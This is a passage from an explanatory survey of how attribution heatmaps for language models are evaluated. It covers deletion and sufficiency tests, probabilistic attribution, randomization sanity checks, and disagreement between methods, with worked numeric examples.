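| π-Soft-NC | Grad-ELLM | Grad-ELLM |
| π-Soft-NS | DeepLIFT | plain gradient and gradient × input |
| π-Soft-NC, fixed attention | Value Zeroing | Grad-ELLM |
| π-Soft-NS, fixed attention | DeepLIFT | plain gradient |
| Deletion | Value Zeroing | last-layer attention |
| Insertion | DeepLIFT | plain gradient |

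No method is clearly best on sufficiency. On Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the eight methods score between 0.487 and 0.505, all clearly above the 0.427 for random scores. Gradient × input is the only method in the top three on both smaller models.

In the curves behind these averages, most methods did better than random scores only when the target share was above one half. On SST-2 with Llama, their advantage in sufficiency was mostly limited to shares between 0.5 and 0.65, and their advantage in comprehensiveness appeared only from about 0.6. This is less encouraging for anyone reading a heatmap, who normally looks at the few brightest words, a much smaller share. Huang and Chan can't say whether the methods rank the top words badly or a model can't do the task with so little context.

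### Other tests on recent models

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* got a clearer result by testing realistic errors. It took 60 cases in which a language model had produced a wrong token and counted how many of the top-scored input tokens had to be masked before the model gave a different token a higher probability. Masking by AttnLRP or CP-LRP scores achieved this in all 60 cases, while masking by a plain gradient score sometimes failed. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the gradient scores were highest for words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which were largely irrelevant to the error. But the test only requires that the wrong token no longer ranks first, which might also happen because masking has damaged the prompt.

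Deletion tests can also favour a narrow kind of explanation. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaced top-scored tokens with whitespace and found that removing the tokens chosen by integrated gradients caused large drops in accuracy on HateXplain, a hate speech detection dataset. These tokens were a few explicitly toxic words, and integrated gradients missed less obvious words that the context made important. *DMDIntel*'s own method found a broader set of words and ranked first or second throughout the test.

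Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid blank tokens altogether. They compare the probability of a response *r* to the full prompt *p* with its average probability over all the tokens *v* that could stand at position *i*:

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_v P(r\mid p_{i\to v})\,P(v\mid p_{-i})}$$

Here $p_{i\to v}$ is the prompt with *v* at position *i*, and $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without that position. The method weights each replacement by the model's probability for it, given the words on both sides. A decoder-only model predicts only from left to right, so the method computes these weights with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of *v* after the preceding words by the probability of the remaining prompt after *v*, then rescales the results to sum to one.

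Suppose the prompt contains "the plot was dull" and the response is "Negative". The candidates for the last word of the phrase are "good", "long" and "dull", with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability of "Negative" is 0.1 with "good", 0.6 with "long" and 0.9 with "dull". The weighted average is 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.41, so "dull" scores log(0.9/0.41) = 0.79. A negative score means that likely replacements would, on average, have made the response more probable.

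Because implausible replacements get little weight, the altered prompts mostly resemble real text, which answers much of the objection by Hase and colleagues. But a token that is almost certain given the other words, such as the last piece of a familiar name, always scores close to zero, even if the model uses it.

Shilpika and colleagues compared their method with gradient × input, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley scores, LIME, occlusion (removing one token at a time) and ReAGent. They measured infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3 1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They conclude that their scores were better than the others or close to them in most cases. This is modest evidence, because they tested only seven prompts and no model with more than 2 billion parameters, and the results appear only as charts. The method also takes a lot of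 compute, since each prompt position requires a run for every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries in many current models.

Another way to test a token's score is to change the token and see whether the output improves, as in one of their examples. Llama-3.2-1B gave a confused answer to a question that began with the word "Passage". The token "age" had a negative score, and the model's top replacement for it was "entence". Changing "Passage" to either "Sentence" or the meaningless "Passentence" produced a coherent answer.

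### Randomizing the model

A heatmap that reflects what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes two checks based on this idea, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image heatmaps in 2018. One replaces the model's weights with random numbers. The other trains the model on random labels, so that it can't learn anything useful about the classes. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed. Many of the others still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero when the network's predictions were no better than chance.

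According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Grad-CAM's maps changed a lot as the randomization moved from the last layer towards the first. Gradient × input kept the outline of the object because it multiplies the gradient by the image. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed.

The randomization check can expose scores that do well in deletion tests, such as the embedding length in Abbasi and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2. Randomizing every layer above the embeddings would not change this score. But passing the check proves little, since a method that draws new random numbers each time would also pass.

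A method can also fail the test for other reasons. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the original tests ignored the signs of the scores and that the same method can pass on one task and fail on another. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose three tokens have scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 before randomization and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 afterwards. The cosine similarity is 0.99, even though the highest score has moved from the second token to the first.

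This happened with a transformer for medical images in *qZACH-ViT* (2026). After full randomization, the model's built-in heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, but the overlap between the two heatmaps' top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. A gradient-weighted version of rollout had a cosine similarity close to 1, though its rankings also changed. Integrated gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628.

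For text, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomized a BERT sentiment model layer by layer and computed integrated gradients for the sentence "it is such a fantastic movie". The infidelity of the scores was 0.747 for the trained model, 0.016 after randomizing the classification head, and 0.001 after randomizing the next layer as well. Lower infidelity is supposed to mean a more faithful heatmap, but here it probably fell because the randomized model's output hardly responded to changes in the text, which left little to predict wrongly. Infidelity is therefore useful only for comparing methods on the same model.

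A related problem has appeared in larger language models, though with sparse autoencoders rather than token heatmaps. Sparse autoencoders split hidden states into many separate features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) studied them on Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters, using a language model to describe each feature and an automatic test to score the descriptions. The scores were similar for trained and randomized transformers, so a good score did not show that the features reflected anything the transformer had learned.

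### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different heatmaps for the same model and text. Some of the disagreement comes from how the heatmaps are compared. If one method scores three words 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 and another scores them 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02, they differ on the top word but share the same top two. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) chooses the number of top words for each set of scores based on where the scores drop. This increased agreement between methods, especially for integrated gradients and gradient × input.

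Attribution methods still disagree considerably on recent language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses attribution to check whether a model's written explanation depends on the same input words as its answer. When LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same sets of explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions, they chose the same best explanation only about 20% of the time. Training a model to score better under one method did little to improve its score under the other.

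Disagreement between two methods doesn't show which is wrong, or that either is, because they may measure different things. Attention × gradient and token removal did so for "oddly" in "oddly charming mess". *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that comparing the methods' faithfulness would be key to explaining why they disagree. But tests of faithfulness also disagree. In Zhao and Aletras's experiments, soft comprehensiveness rated DeepLIFT above random scores more often than it did any other method, while ordinary comprehensiveness placed DeepLIFT second to last.

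Even a single method can give unstable results when the model changes slightly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten copies of a language model with small random changes to the weights and ranked the tokens of test sentences by attention. The average rank correlation between copies was 0.637. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons, and "extremely" and "poor" swapped places half the time. When the copies were fine-tuned instead, only 14.5% of the pairs were unstable. The paper calls this evidence preliminary and suggests that neighbouring words share information, so each copy can divide the credit between those words differently.
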